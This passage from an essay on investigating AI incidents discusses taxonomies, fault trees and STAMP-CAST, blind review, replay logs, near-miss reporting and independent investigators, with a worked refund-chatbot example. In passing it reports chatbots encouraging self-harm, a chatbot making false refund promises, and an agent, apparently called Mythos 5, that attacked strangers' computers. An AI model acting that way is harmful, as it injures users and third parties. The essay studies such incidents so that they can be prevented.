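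Sidhu and colleagues let reporters select any number of contributing factors from nine options, including "organisational context", "governance or policy gaps" and "unknown". Reporters also mark dates and numbers of victims as known, estimated or unknown, much as GMF's annotators mark their labels.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimate whether a type of harm is growing faster than people's exposure to it. If experts can't agree on a plausible range, or the range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains, and they treat that abstention as a finding.

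Their own example shows that a confident label can depend on whether the analyst counts incidents or harms. They searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2024 they found two incidents and counted two harms. For 2025 they found 12 incidents and counted between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, presumably because three of the entries each covered many people. An analyst could use the same search to report a sixfold rise in incidents or at least a 5,000-fold rise in harms.

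The main reason to allow multiple labels per incident is that allowing only one can reverse the ranking of two causes when they are counted. If "unknown" is an option, busy reporters may tick it everywhere. A company could discourage this by requiring them to note what evidence would settle the question.

### Use two unlike frameworks and state the stop rule

After a serious incident, one analyst could trace the events with a fault tree while another, who hasn't seen the first analysis, maps the controls with STAMP-CAST. Their report would list the factors both found and those only one found. Using two frameworks helps because either one may have no place for some kinds of cause.

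Analyzing an incident with a second method can reveal many factors that the first one missed. Analyses of the *Sewol* ferry disaster that used different methods shared as few as 8% of their factors. But some of the added factors may be wrong, so a factor that only one analyst found needs support from a log, an email or an interview before anyone spends money addressing it. Using a second method roughly doubles the cost of the analysis.

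Some companies already employ people who use different frameworks. *Beyond the 'Fix-It' Treadmill* describes a three-month study of how 12 engineers at one software company used postmortems. Developers used the term "root cause" twice as often as security engineers, who used it twice as often as operations engineers. The company's postmortem discussions focused on what each team had believed about the system and where those beliefs differed.

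One of its incidents happened because a customer-support team in another state was receiving reports of many security problems and had no way to contact the security engineers. The company put the two groups in touch and arranged training. An analyst looking only for faulty software could easily have missed this cause.

The study didn't measure whether outages became rarer, and the researcher had chosen a high-performing company. Most other companies work differently. In an industry survey, 91% of respondents said the main purpose of their postmortem meetings and documents was to record fixes.

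Each analyst should also state where they stopped and why, as Ladkin requires. For example, an analyst might write, "We stopped at the launch decision because the supplier wouldn't share its test results." Readers would then know that nobody has examined the supplier's tests, when they might otherwise assume the tests were fine. Sidhu and colleagues' template for initial and follow-up reports has no field for this. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a statement changes what readers do, but it adds only a sentence to a report.

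### Hide the outcome from some reviewers

To judge a decision fairly, an investigator can collect the documents that existed when people made it and reconstruct what made sense to them. Some reviewers should then judge the decision from this material alone, without knowing the outcome.

Knowing how a decision turned out affects even people who assess decisions as part of their job. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors scored diagnostic decisions in six cases. Each case had two versions, differing only in a final sentence about how the patient fared. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, close to the failing mark of 5. Most of the supervisors' comments were about the trainee's process, so telling reviewers to concentrate on the process probably isn't enough to remove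 this effect.

Hiding the outcome from reviewers takes care. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* warns that an assessor who doesn't know which treatment a patient received can still be biased by a summary from someone who does. Similarly, an employee who knows about the false refund promise may put every email about refunds at the front of the file. The shop could avoid this by giving reviewers everything people at the launch meeting received. It should also include files from launches that went well, because reviewers who receive only one file will guess that something went wrong.

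In a small company, everyone may already know about the incident, so the reviewers have to come from outside. Reviewers who don't know the outcome also lack some evidence, since a bad outcome is a reason to suspect a bad process. They are therefore better suited to judging whether somebody acted reasonably than to finding out what went wrong.

### Keep logs that allow replay

Sidhu and colleagues advise companies to record a system's inputs, outputs, version and settings, along with a time-stamped history of changes to the model, its safeguards and its tools. They also advise recording who approved each deployment and storing the records so that tampering can be detected. With such logs, an investigator can replay an incident to test what would have prevented it, instead of guessing. The approval records are important because an investigator who relies on replays alone is more likely to favour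 technical explanations.

The replays of Mythos 5 are good evidence that this practice can improve an explanation. They showed that mistaken identity couldn't fully account for the attack, which nobody could have established from news reports. They don't show whether better explanations lead to fewer incidents. Sidhu and colleagues derive their guidelines from standards, laws and earlier research, and don't test them.

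The greatest risk of keeping logs may be to privacy. People tell chatbots about their health and debts, and attackers can sometimes identify people in supposedly anonymous data. Sidhu and colleagues recommend collecting as little personal data as possible, but acknowledge that this can leave too little information to trace an incident. Logs also create legal risk, and Wei and Heim note that companies afraid of lawsuits may keep fewer records.

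### Collect near misses and ordinary successes

Near misses give investigators more cases to study before anyone gets hurt. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% minor or temporary harm, and under 1% major harm.

*The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* explains that near-miss reporting relies on the assumption that near misses and harmful incidents have the same causes. This is plausible for a false refund promise that an employee happens to catch, but less so for rare disasters. A company that corrected a thousand such promises would learn little from them about an agent that attacks strangers' computers.

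Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for monitoring AI near misses. The usual model for such a system is aviation's voluntary reporting scheme, which has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. NASA runs the scheme and removes names from the reports, and with certain exceptions the aviation regulator can't use them to punish anyone.

The American railway industry copied the scheme, but only 23 of 800 companies took part. Wei and Heim think AI developers may also be hard to persuade to join, because they compete fiercely and already share little about their models.

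Records of ordinary successes help investigators check a supposed cause, because failures alone can't show whether the same factor was also common in successes. Suppose a company finds that 9 of its 10 harmful launches were rushed. If 9 of its 10 successful launches were also rushed, haste alone doesn't explain the difference in outcomes.

A company can easily collect more reports than it can use. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites a study in which only 3% of reported incidents had written recommendations for preventing a repeat. Carefully reading a random sample of reports is probably more useful than storing all of them unread.

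### Bring in independent investigators

Investigators who work for the organisation involved have reasons to stop looking once they find a convenient cause. Wei and Heim point to the NTSB as an alternative. It is partly insulated from politics and has no regulatory power, whereas a regulator may prefer not to hear about incidents that reflect badly on its own work. The NTSB also lets outside parties take part in investigations, and the access to evidence gives them a reason to cooperate.

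Aviation has become much safer, but it adopted many reforms, so it is impossible to tell from its record how much independent investigation contributed. Independence also removes a motive for bias, but investigators may still use the same analytic framework. The NTSB, which is independent, still put the distracted operator first in its probable cause for the Tempe crash. Outside investigators also need direct access to logs and staff, because without it they may depend on the organization's own account, as the regulator did in the Swedish hospital case.

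Investigations like those of the NTSB are slow and expensive. The NTSB took 20 months to report on the Tempe crash, and Uber had changed its software by then. Governments could reserve such investigations for the most serious incidents, while a small company could ask an engineer from another firm to spend a day on its case.

### The refund case again

Suppose the refund shop applies all of these practices and revisits its three original recommendations. The findings below are invented to illustrate how the lessons could change, and they are not evidence that the lessons would change.

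| Original recommendation | New finding | Revised recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | In replays, a policy look-up cuts false promises from 12 in 20 to 3 in 20 | Add the look-up and postpone retraining |
| Have a person approve every message that commits the shop to paying money | In 400 ordinary refund conversations, 10 of the 12 false promises concern opened goods | Send questions about opened goods to a person |
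| Have the refunds team test and approve each launch | Blind reviewers find the launch no worse than four successful ones, none of which included a policy test | Change the process for every launch, without disciplining the manager |
| None | Warehouse staff had heard three similar complaints and didn't know whom to tell | Let the warehouse report problems to the chatbot team |

The person writing the account learns of the warehouse complaints by interviewing everyone who dealt with the customer. The engineer has no reason to include them in the fault tree, but the auditor's STAMP-CAST diagram has an obvious gap where customer feedback should be. The report labels the incident a model issue, an organisational issue and a governance gap. It marks the reason the model invented the rule as "unknown", and states that the analysis stopped at the supplier, which wouldn't answer questions. An engineer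 from another retailer checks the work and asks why the directors wanted the chatbot by Christmas.

The sample of ordinary conversations makes the biggest difference to the estimated workload. If 40 of the 400 conversations are about opened goods, having a person handle that 10% would prevent 10 of the 12 false promises, or 83%. With only 12 cases, the true share could be as low as about half. Even so, this is a much better trade-off than the head of support's original plan.

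All of this would be too much work for a shop to do over one pair of headphones. Writing the account, choosing the labels and stating the stop rule might take an hour, and the three earlier complaints would then be a good reason to do the rest.

### Can anyone still compare incidents?

If one company uses AcciMap and another uses fault trees, a regulator may struggle to combine their reports. This is a serious problem because some patterns are visible only across many companies. Wei and Heim describe the effects of a lack of coordination in American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 incident reporting requirements. Some of these duplicate each other, and the fragmentation makes the data hard to combine.

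One approach is for every report to include a small common core of information, with deeper analysis optional. *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)* describes a model for this core from health care, the World Health Organization's minimal information model, which covers what happened, why it happened and what people did in response. For AI incidents, the core could also include the system's version, the people harmed, and whether each answer is known, estimated or unknown. A company could then attach an AcciMap or a set of GMF labels as the optional analysis.

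Companies can also agree on which question to ask without agreeing on an accident model. Mengesha and colleagues specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which harmful event to count and over what period. For example, when customers ask a shopping chatbot about refunds, how many conversations per month contain a promise the shop won't honour? Two shops could compare their answers even if one blames its AI model and the other its launch process.

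The core is still a framework, so its fields will determine what companies compare. If it has a field for the model but none for the launch approval, they will mostly compare models. But adding a field for every possible cause would defeat the purpose of having a core. Project NARRATE's researchers note that hospital incident reports often leave out causes, underlying conditions and follow-up actions, so a long core would probably produce many blank fields.

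### Does everyone's fault become nobody's?

The other objection is that system-wide explanations let people avoid responsibility. If a report lists the model, the launch process, the warehouse and the Christmas deadline as causes, each person involved can blame somebody else.

Naming a responsible company doesn't guarantee that it will answer for the harm. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Isabel Richards, Claire Benn and Miri Zilka studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Editors had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 of the incidents, as responses. Only 5 of these reports were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered, and they included little about what the company had learned. In other cases, companies shifted the blame. For example, after a hospital's sepsis-prediction algorithm made far more errors than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson for the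 developer said customers could tailor it themselves.

Incidents in which one known organisation both developed and deployed the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with responses. Most of the latter involved deepfakes, and the responses came from people such as victims, parents and lawmakers. These figures depend on what journalists covered and editors tagged. A public response also isn't the same as accountability, since a company could pay compensation without saying anything in public.

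Blaming individuals can also hide an organisation's role. Richards and colleagues found that lawmakers responding to deepfakes concentrated almost entirely on the people who made them, and gave much less attention to the social media companies that let those people post anonymously. A system-wide analysis could have included both the creators and the companies.

Such an analysis can still hold people responsible if it states who could have changed each factor and who must change it now. At the refund shop, the manager could have asked for a refund test, the directors could have moved the deadline, and only the supplier could have retrained the model. That list is more useful to a court or an employer than the statement that "the system failed".

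Punishment is better left to a process separate from learning. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely combine learning with accountability, because people are reluctant to report to an agency that might fine them. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* likewise identifies punitive workplaces as a major deterrent to reporting. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. The survey measured intentions rather than behavior, and nobody knows whether AI engineers would react the same way.

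Separating the safety inquiry from legal proceedings disadvantages victims, who may need the inquiry's findings to prove their case. A reasonable compromise is to protect what people tell the inquiry but not the underlying logs and emails, which a court could still demand. Some matters needn't wait for either process. For example, the shop can refund the customer the day she complains, before anybody knows why the chatbot made the promise.
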